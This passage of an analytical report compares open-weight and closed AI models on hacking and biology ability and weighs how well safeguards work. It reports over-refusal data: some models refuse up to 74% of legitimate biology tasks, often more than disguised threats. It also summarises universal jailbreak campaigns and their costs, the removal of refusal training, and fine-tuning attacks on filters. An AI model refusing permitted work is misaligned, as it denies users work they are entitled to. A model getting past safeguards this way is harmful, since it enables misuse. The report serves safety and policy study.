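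Epoch AI's estimate of the lag looks slightly longer than AISI's, possibly because the two count from different dates. AISI compares release dates. Epoch AI's newsletter of 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) compares "today's best open-weight model" with closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier, which suggests that Epoch AI counted back from October. If so, the lag was nearly two months shorter when Z.ai released the weights, well within AISI's range.

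Another way to measure the lag is to time how long one ability takes to reach open models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) from start to finish on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 is also strong at this. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. If they are right, the ability took between four and five months to reach a model that anyone can download, though GLM-5.3 may be less capable at it than Mythos Preview.

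### A short lag can hide a large difference in level

CAISI's cyber scale put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, so in time it trailed by only four months. By then, however, closed models had moved well beyond Opus 4.6. The scores in this table are percentages from CAISI's assessment:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
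| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public test of software repair) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (private test of rewriting software) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models score so high on the tests in the first two rows that those tests can barely distinguish them, so GLM-5.2's similar scores don't show that it has caught up. The differences are large on the harder tests, and the largest relative difference is on ExploitBench, the test closest to what an attacker would want a model to do.

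ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns points for up to 16 achievements, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. Mythos Preview earned 2.7 times as many points as GLM-5.2, even though Anthropic had announced it about two months before GLM-5.2 came out.

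It is unclear how this difference in scores translates into harm. A model earns some points for crashing the browser even if it can never take control of it, but a crash alone is of little use to an attacker. A model with half the points might therefore produce far fewer than half as many working exploits, though an attacker may need only one.

As an illustration, if harm were proportional to the ExploitBench score, an attacker limited to GLM-5.2 could do 37% of the harm possible with Mythos Preview, so keeping attackers away from Mythos Preview would prevent 63% of that harm. With a four-month lag and a hazard that doubles every 12 months, the moving-frontier formula puts the reduction at only 21%. The formula assumes steady growth, whereas Mythos Preview was a jump. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, another closed model from April, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability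 since its testing began.

A few weeks after GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, Kimi K3, narrowed this gap. CAISI measured it at 32% on ExploitBench. That would still put it behind Opus 4.8, but it closed more than half of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8.

Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 on its main index when Moonshot opened it to paying users on 23 October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. On this evidence, an open-weight model was about to come close to the frontier.

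A week after Moonshot published the weights, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 166 for Fable 5.1. That 8-point gain is as large as the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. On Raschka's scale, Fable 5.2 scores 368 and Kimi 337. Kimi's 93-day lag is correct, but it shows little of how far ahead the leading model had moved.

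### Which way the measurements err

Training for public tests makes open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are, and the difference between public and private test results suggests this effect is large. Other errors make open-weight models look further behind than they are.

Weak elicitation can make open-weight models score below their real ability. Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of a model, for instance by finding the right instructions and tools. AISI made no special effort to do this for the open-weight models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI based its mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 on runs with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and the scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Attackers can go further than the testers did by training an open-weight model on the task they care about.

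Measured lags can leave out the time when a closed model exists but the public can't use it. Raschka counts only publicly available models, and Epoch AI counts only models with enough public test results, but companies often have better ones in-house. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, then 114 days passed before the public could use Fable. Counting from the end of training would add those 114 days to the 175-day lag of Amazon's Ergo, which matched Fable 5.

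Whether to count those months in the lag depends on what the lag is used for. A company doesn't need refusals or classifiers to stop the public from misusing a model that the public can't reach, so the value of those safeguards depends on the lag from public release. The earlier date is a better starting point for measuring how long defenders have to prepare, provided they get access or at least a warning. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview when it announced the model in April, two months before the public release of Fable 5.

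CAISI and AISI also both compare what the models can do, which is not always what the public can get them to do. CAISI ran its capability tests with the closed models' outer safeguards switched off. Someone whom Opus 4.8 keeps blocking may already get more help from a weaker model that complies, so an attacker may have reason to switch well before open-weight models catch up. The toy models account for this by treating safeguards separately.

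#### The cost of running a large model

A model that is free to download still costs money to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, so at one byte each, its weights alone take up 3 terabytes of memory. That is more than 20 of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips can hold together, and few criminals own that much hardware.

They can rent one, or pay a company that already runs the model. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, half the price of Opus 5.5. AISI found that a full run on its range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

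An attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 45 attempts with the DeepSeek model for each attempt with Opus 4.5. Tests that give every model the same number of tokens don't account for this advantage. The extra attempts help only on tasks the cheaper model solves occasionally.

Hosting companies can see what their customers do, so attackers who want both low cost and privacy have to run smaller models on their own hardware, where the lag is longer. In an August 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from up to a year earlier. A state intelligence service, however, can afford to run Kimi K3.1 Pro privately on the day the weights come out.

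### Is the lag shrinking?

AISI's figures suggest that the gap is narrowing, at least for hacking. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 found a lag of 6 to 10 months. By July 2026, the lag was 4 to 7 months. The newer figure is based on two open-weight models, which AISI chose as candidates for the most capable at the time.

Cloutier and colleagues see a much longer trend, in which the time open-weight models take to match closed ones roughly halves from one era of language models to the next. They define three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic work) and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. Each era has its own benchmarks, since the old ones are too easy by then. In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5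 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

Three eras are weak evidence for a trend, and the last step is a halving only if the lag is measured from Opus 4.5 rather than GPT-5.2. The middle figure may also be too high. The forum study and Raschka both find that the original R1 matched o1-preview after 4.3 months. If they are right, the trend disappears, because open-weight models took slightly longer to catch up in the agentic era than in the reasoning era.

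The forum study reaches the opposite conclusion. In its data, the lag was shortest in January 2025, around the release of R1, and has grown since on both public and private benchmarks. Their agreement is some evidence that the growth is real, because the two groups have no benchmarks in common. But R1's release was an unusually good moment for open models, and a lag measured from its lowest point will almost inevitably rise. According to the study, DeepSeek V4 had so far shortened the gap less than expected, though new test results for it could still change the findings.

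Epoch AI's two estimates of the lag, 3.5 months and then four, don't establish whether it is growing. The first averages over levels of capability and the second over days, and four months is well inside the first estimate's margin of error. Raschka's release-day lags show no steady trend either: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag may well be getting shorter in cyber and staying about the same elsewhere, but the evidence is too noisy to rule out a slow increase.

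There is also no agreement about how the gap will change. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert finds it surprising that the leading closed models have not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers have. He still expects the American closed developers to draw clearly ahead. He thinks Chinese developers of open-weight models could have trouble raising money as soon as late 2026, which would affect their models 3 to 9 months later. Closed companies also see how people use their coding agents at work, and he thinks this information is increasingly valuable for training.

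In *Prediction*, Jamie Dborin, founder of the AI company Doubleword, instead extrapolated the lag down to zero and forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on that date.

### Biology

None of these studies measures a lag in biology, although biological weapons are the danger that led companies to rely on safeguards. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biological questions than the American models did. But CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so the test can't show whether GLM-5.2 has as much biological knowledge as a closed model.

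The closest substitutes are general science tests. GLM-5.2 came within two percentage points of Mythos Preview on GPQA Diamond, which includes biology, but almost every recent model does well on that test. On FrontierScience, which has harder olympiad-style problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%. Neither test measures whether a model could help someone fix a failed laboratory procedure, which is closer to the help a would-be bioterrorist would need.

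It is risky to assume that the lag in one field applies to another. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, and lags differ between skills. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, open-weight models trailed by about seven months at a time when the best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. The lag could be shorter in biology than in hacking if most of the relevant knowledge is in published papers that every developer trains on. It could also be longer if open-weight developers put most of their effort into coding, where they have customers and well-known benchmarks to compete on.

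## Experiments on safeguards in closed and open models

An attacker who switches from a leading closed model to an open-weight one usually gives up some capability for a model that refuses fewer harmful requests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how far the open-weight model lags behind and how well each model's safeguards work. The attacker has no reason to switch if the closed model's safeguards are easy to get past, and switching may not help if the open-weight model lacks the dangerous knowledge and restoring it is expensive.

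### Attacks on closed models

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks down into building blocks and wrote a toolkit that automatically recombines them. It then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four closed models to look for universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. An attacker who finds one can reuse it instead of finding a new jailbreak for every question.

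The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaking Gemini cost less than $300. For Grok, an attack that worked only on hacking requests cost $24, less than half the price of one that worked in every field. Some of the successful attacks used components that anyone could find on public forums in about fifteen minutes.

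These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, using jailbreaking expertise produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI estimated that jailbreaking the two strongest models would cost more than $14,000, but it held some attacks back, so the actual cost could be lower.

In Anthropic's own tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple attacks between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, but FAR.AI, which sells no models, couldn't bypass Claude's safeguards either.

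So the best safeguards stop the easy, reusable attacks that an attacker without much skill would rely on. This gives such a person a reason to leave Claude for something else, as the substitution premise assumes.

### Disguised threats and honest research

A more careful attacker might disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research, and closed models handle this badly. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a paper from LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, describes a test called BioSecBench-Refusal. For this test, 14 specialists wrote 46 fictional tasks that look like real research but conceal a hazard, and adapted 61 legitimate tasks from published papers. LatchBio gave the tasks to 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent.

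The combinations refused between 1% and 62% of the disguised threats and between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks. Nearly all refused legitimate tasks more often than threats. Claude Opus models had the highest refusal rates for both.

LatchBio thinks the filters react mainly to wording. Combinations that refused more threats also tended to refuse more legitimate tasks (correlation 0.91), as one would expect if the same surface features triggered both kinds of refusal. The legitimate tasks were full of words like "pathogen", which the specialists had avoided when writing the threats. With GPT-5.5, the filter on OpenAI's API blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks before they reached the model, and the model itself refused only 4%.

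Because the specialists wrote the threats to get past filters, the results don't show how often filters miss real attackers. Someone who can disguise a weapons project this well may need less help from a model than a novice. Still, even the best closed models can be misused.

Some refusals of honest users' requests look avoidable. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three biology prompts. The prompts in each set frame the task in the same way and differ only in how risky the biology is. Nine of the tested models refuse at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but the same nine refuse anywhere from 3% (Grok 4.20) to 91% (Kimi K2.6) of the harmless ones.

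An open-weight model can be extremely cautious as delivered, as Kimi K2.6 is. A low rate of false refusals doesn't show that a model can resist attack. Another Grok model, Grok 4.5, was the easiest to break in FAR.AI's tests.

False refusals push honest users towards open-weight models, as happened to Hugging Face's security team. Safeguards engineers can therefore do useful work by making filters more precise, even if this doesn't stop any more attackers. More precise filters help defenders who need to read attack code, and they also help biologists. The spread of open-weight models reduces this benefit less than it reduces the benefit of blocking attackers, because many customers would still rather use the best closed model.

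### Switching to a weaker closed model

FAR.AI concludes from its results that overall security depends heavily on the available frontier models with the weakest safeguards. Grok 4.5 therefore reduces the value of Claude's safeguards just as an open-weight model would.

The lag in the toy models should therefore measure how far the best poorly guarded model, open or closed, trails the frontier, because an attacker doesn't care whether the weights of a model that complies are public. Suppose that open-weight models are 5 months behind the frontier and a closed model with weak safeguards is 2 months behind. If the hazard doubles every 6 months, perfect safeguards on the leading models avert 21% of the hazard, compared with 44% if every closed model had strong safeguards.

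A closed model with weak safeguards is also more convenient for attackers, who don't need to find hardware to run it, but its developer can fix the safeguards. Some time after Grok 4.6's release, LatchBio tested the version xAI was then serving. It did better on BioSecBench-Refusal than any other model LatchBio had tested, and much better than earlier versions. The benchmark doesn't include jailbreaks, so Grok 4.6 may still be easy to jailbreak in the way FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5. However, FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already run defences against each class.

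A company with strong safeguards might therefore prevent more harm by helping a careless rival copy them than by improving them further. FAR.AI has tried to make copying easier with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that every frontier model should withstand and is based entirely on defences already in use.

### Refusals in open-weight models

Open-weight models come with some safeguards too. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models tested, but more than the American ones.

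CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench. The tasks don't state a malicious purpose, and each could run to 300 turns. The model never refused. Its refusals therefore seem to depend heavily on how the user describes the work.

CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easy GLM-5.2 is to misuse, because it used only prompts and did not remove the refusal training, which anyone who runs the weights can do. The results are some evidence of what a casual user can get from the model, but very little evidence of what a competent attacker can.

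Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which could add their own filters. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six freely available classifiers on 33 of the company's disguised threats and 40 of its legitimate tasks. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but it also blocked 55% of the legitimate work. Nvidia's Nemotron classifier let 88% of the legitimate work through but caught only 9% of the threats.

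Llama Guard 4 often caught threats for the wrong reason. It flagged most of the threats it caught as "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because they contained scripts or sequence files. Over repeated runs, legitimate research triggered its weapons category 34 times, while threats triggered it three times. Most of these classifiers are for general use, and their developers may never have trained them on such tasks. But a hosting company wanting a free, ready-made biology filter would have to choose from products like these.

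#### As useful for harm?

An open-weight model that rarely refuses may still be a poor substitute for a closed model if it can't do the task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to build exploits or attack networks. But on ExploitBench, K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable closed models, with their outer safeguards switched off, reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3's 32% score on the benchmark therefore came entirely from partial progress.

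The difference was smaller on the simulated company network "The Last Ones", where Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best closed models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack by adapting publicly known techniques.

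How much an attacker lost by switching to K3 in July 2026 therefore depended on the target. Someone who needed a new browser exploit lost almost everything, while a criminal looking for small, badly defended companies lost much less and could make up for K3's unreliability by attacking more of them. GLM-5.3 has since reduced the loss for attackers who need new browser exploits.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

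A developer can estimate what attackers will be able to do with a model's weights by attacking the model itself before publishing them. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its two open-weight models. OpenAI used a method it called malicious fine-tuning, further training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. For biology, the model practiced tasks related to creating biological threats and could browse the web. For hacking, it solved security puzzles as a coding agent.

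Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High capability" level in both fields. The trained gpt-oss was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models but did not greatly advance what open-weight models could do. These results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The study supported the release in August 2025, but both of its comparisons are less reassuring now. The rating of o3 was already less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI had just put ChatGPT agent in the higher category even though it did about as well as o3 on OpenAI's danger tests. The best open-weight models of 2026 are also much more capable than o3. The comparison with other open-weight models gets easier to pass whenever anyone publishes a stronger one, so a series of developers could each truthfully report a marginal increase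 in danger while the total increase was large.

Other developers have mostly not followed OpenAI's example. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. Published safety tests of any sort are rare among the companies that now lead. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveyed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested more models privately.

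Without such tests, outsiders can't tell how much better a substitute an open-weight model becomes once an attacker has trained it further.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place. Data filtering tries to prevent the model from learning it at all, by removing documents before training starts. O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The filter worked in three steps:

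1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to potential threats.
2. Software searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents had too few of them to raise suspicion and went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, read the rest and decided which to remove.

The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents for the main phase of training and 9.4% for a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed about 5% of the documents there. Filtering needed less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

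The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about harmless biology used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to complete an answer without seeing a list of options, and their general abilities did not suffer.

To test whether the protection would last, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models, as an attacker might, on the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the key terms. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the parameters) and about 300 million tokens of text. That was more than ten times the resistance of earlier defences, which developers add after the main training.

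One of those earlier defences, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled it, but the same fine-tuning left the filtered models as ignorant as before.

#### Supplying the information at run time

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the summary of the relevant scientific paper. The filtered models did well when they were given the summary with the question. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

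This is a serious weakness, because people now routinely connect models to search tools. But a model has to find the right documents and judge them before it can use them, and human experts are better at this than novices. Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of language models, but they knew of no direct test in large ones. Filtering may therefore still hinder a novice who doesn't know which papers to look for, while doing little to stop a trained biologist.

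The effect of filtering also depends on how developers do it. Casper and colleagues report that one version had no effect on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics, or for tendencies such as toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, whereas a tendency doesn't depend on particular facts. They tested only small models on questions about one stand-in subject, so the results may not carry over to a model with trillions of parameters.

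### How much resistance is enough

Stephen Casper, one of the two lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, is cautious about the field as a whole. In a November 2025 talk, he credited data filtering with a roughly tenfold gain in tamper resistance, but said that the best defences added after the main training usually hold for only "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps.

In their later paper on open problems, Casper and colleagues write that the inventors of a defence often report that a model resists fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other people attack the defences, the best result Casper and colleagues know of is resistance for several hundred steps. The 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* come from the team that built the defence, so independent attackers might break it in fewer.

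Even 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Casper and colleagues say that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more, but they think getting the data may be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they cover fairly harmless material. A dataset about real weapons might require expertise that few attackers have, but nobody knows how good the data would have to be.

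A larger model would be more expensive to retrain. Irregular lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time. That is about 15 times as many active parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so training on the same number of tokens would take about 15 times as much computation. This would raise the cost from tens of dollars to hundreds, and it would be difficult to find enough hardware to hold the model. But larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so an attacker might need fewer tokens.

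Tamper resistance is also a moving target, because computation keeps getting cheaper while a published model stays the same. If the cost of an attack falls by a factor of r each year, a safeguard that is meant to keep the cost above B dollars for t years has to start at:

C = B × r^t

For a safeguard to still cost more than $10,000 to break in three years, it would have to cost about $27,000 to break today if prices fall by a factor of 1.4 a year. If better training methods bring the total decline to a factor of 4.2 a year, it would have to cost about $740,000 today. Both rates are uncertain, but both starting costs are far above tens of dollars.

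An attacker can also ignore any such safeguard once training a similar model from scratch is cheaper than breaking the safeguard, and the cost of training is falling. Coding agents make both training a model and breaking a safeguard easier for people who know little about machine learning.

On present evidence, filtering can delay open-weight models from becoming good substitutes for closed ones in biology, but it can't permanently prevent it. In the fixed-capability model, this delay lengthens the lag L, which makes safeguards on closed models more valuable. The delay also ends as soon as another developer publishes an equally capable model without the filter, so a closed company that wanted the longer lag would have to persuade every leading open-weight developer to filter.

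### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Safeguards on closed models may already affect what open-weight models learn. The Decoder suggests this as one explanation for why Kimi K3 did so much worse at building exploits than on general benchmarks. US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable by training K3 on Fable's best outputs. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about offensive hacking, so data collected this way would contain few examples of it. If this explanation is right, the classifiers reduced the danger from K3 as well as from Claude. The toy models leave out this benefit.

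Any such benefit did not last long. Three months after K3, Moonshot had a model that was far better at hacking, and decided to weaken it before publishing the weights. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws gave these results:

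| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. An attacker who switched from K3 to the released K3.1 Pro could still exploit more than twice as many of the flaws.

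Moonshot said it made the cuts so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. By its own figures it succeeded, since DeepSeek's open-weight model scores higher than the released K3.1 Pro. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have raised the best open-weight score on the table from 85.7% to 90.5%. An attacker can still use DeepSeek's model, which scores only 4.8 percentage points below the uncut K3.1 Pro. Weakening an open-weight model therefore has the same problem as safeguarding a closed one, which is that attackers can use another model instead.

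The cuts may also be easier to reverse than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so the cuts probably affected only the added training, not what K3 had learned. An attacker with enough hardware would start from a model that already solves 81% of the tasks.

Most of the increase in hacking ability came despite the cuts, perhaps because K3.1 Pro also became much better at programming in general. Exploiting a flaw requires many of the same skills as finding and fixing one, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether filtering can separate harmful hacking ability from useful skills. If it can't, open-weight models will remain good substitutes for closed ones in hacking, even if every developer copies Moonshot. Filtering is more likely to work in biology, where a developer can remove a small share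 of the documents and still sell a good coding model.

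## Cyberattacks and cyber defence in 2026 as a test of lead time

If open-weight models remain good substitutes for closed models in hacking, safeguards on closed models can't keep a new hacking ability from attackers for long. Supporters of safeguards can reply that the safeguards only have to hold until defenders have repaired the weaknesses that attackers would use the ability to exploit. Events in 2026 tested this lead-time argument. In April, Anthropic announced a closed model with a new hacking ability and gave it to defenders first. Within five months, anyone could download a model with a similar ability.

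### Origins of the reply

The reply grew out of doubts that anyone could control the spread of AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argued that such control gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper called for society to put more effort into reducing the harm AI does once it has spread.

Toner developed the idea in her 2025 essay on adaptation buffers. She argues that rules aimed at the frontier stay practical because training the best model costs more every year, but that a permanent ban on a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, gets harder to enforce. She says developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of new abilities, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. For cybersecurity,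 she suggests warning the operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks to expect, building the best models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack.

She doesn't promise that this will work, because several threats might arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking. She also excludes AI takeover from the argument, since people have a lot of experience adapting to the misuse of powerful tools but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves. The lead-time reply is therefore a reason to keep misuse safeguards, but not a reason to put less effort into alignment.

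In June 2026, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argued that restrictions could provide a lead of a few months at most. American companies already hid their models' reasoning to stop rivals from copying it, and Anthropic refused Chinese customers, yet the gap between open and closed models had not grown. Once one developer shows that something is possible, others know what to aim for. Better software for running models as agents can also improve a model that is already public. Kapoor concluded that a lead helps only if defenders use it to find and fix flaws. AISI also treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

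### Restricted access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain software much of the internet depends on. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, including some in power, water and health care.

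About 200 organisations is very few compared with the number that need protection. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. But the partners' work also protects people outside their organisations, since a fix to a web browser protects everyone who installs the update. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

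Later in June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The US government then ordered all access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, suspended under export controls. Anthropic later made Fable 5 available again worldwide. It kept the two product lines in November, when it announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and described them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

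Anthropic has said publicly that Fable 5's cyber classifiers are meant to block all requests for things like ransomware, spyware and sabotage of power or water systems. For now, they are also meant to block penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences) and building exploits. Security professionals do both every day, but Anthropic can't yet reliably tell who has permission. The classifiers are meant to allow ordinary defensive work, such as fixing known flaws. They block many requests that are probably harmless, because Anthropic set a wide "safety margin" to catch more of the dangerous ones.

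Some of these rules depend on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. If many of those models could find a flaw, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find it too, so that defenders can fix it.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the same principle. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that let a model discover it then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now rate zero because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. Anthropic therefore expects part of what its safeguards protect to become less important as other tools catch up, much as the lead-time reply assumes.

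For the first two months, however, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from attackers by not releasing it, so the episode arguably supports restricted access more than safeguards. But better safeguards also let a company give a model to more defenders, a benefit that neither toy model includes. In early June, Anthropic was still trying to make safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release, so another researcher on that team might have brought the release forward.

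### What defenders found and fixed

By 22 May, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity.

Mozilla used the time especially well. It fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Some of the bugs could do harm only in combination with others. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes several that would let an attacker who had already taken over the part of Firefox that displays web pages break into the rest of the browser. Automated testing with random inputs rarely finds such bugs, and Mozilla says AI analysis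 checks for them much more thoroughly.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and published these figures for the most serious flaws:

| Stage reached by 22 May | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security experts had checked it | 1,752 |
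| The experts found that it was real | 1,587 |
| They agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had patched it | 75 |

(The 530 reported flaws include some that experts had not checked, because a few maintainers asked to receive findings directly.)

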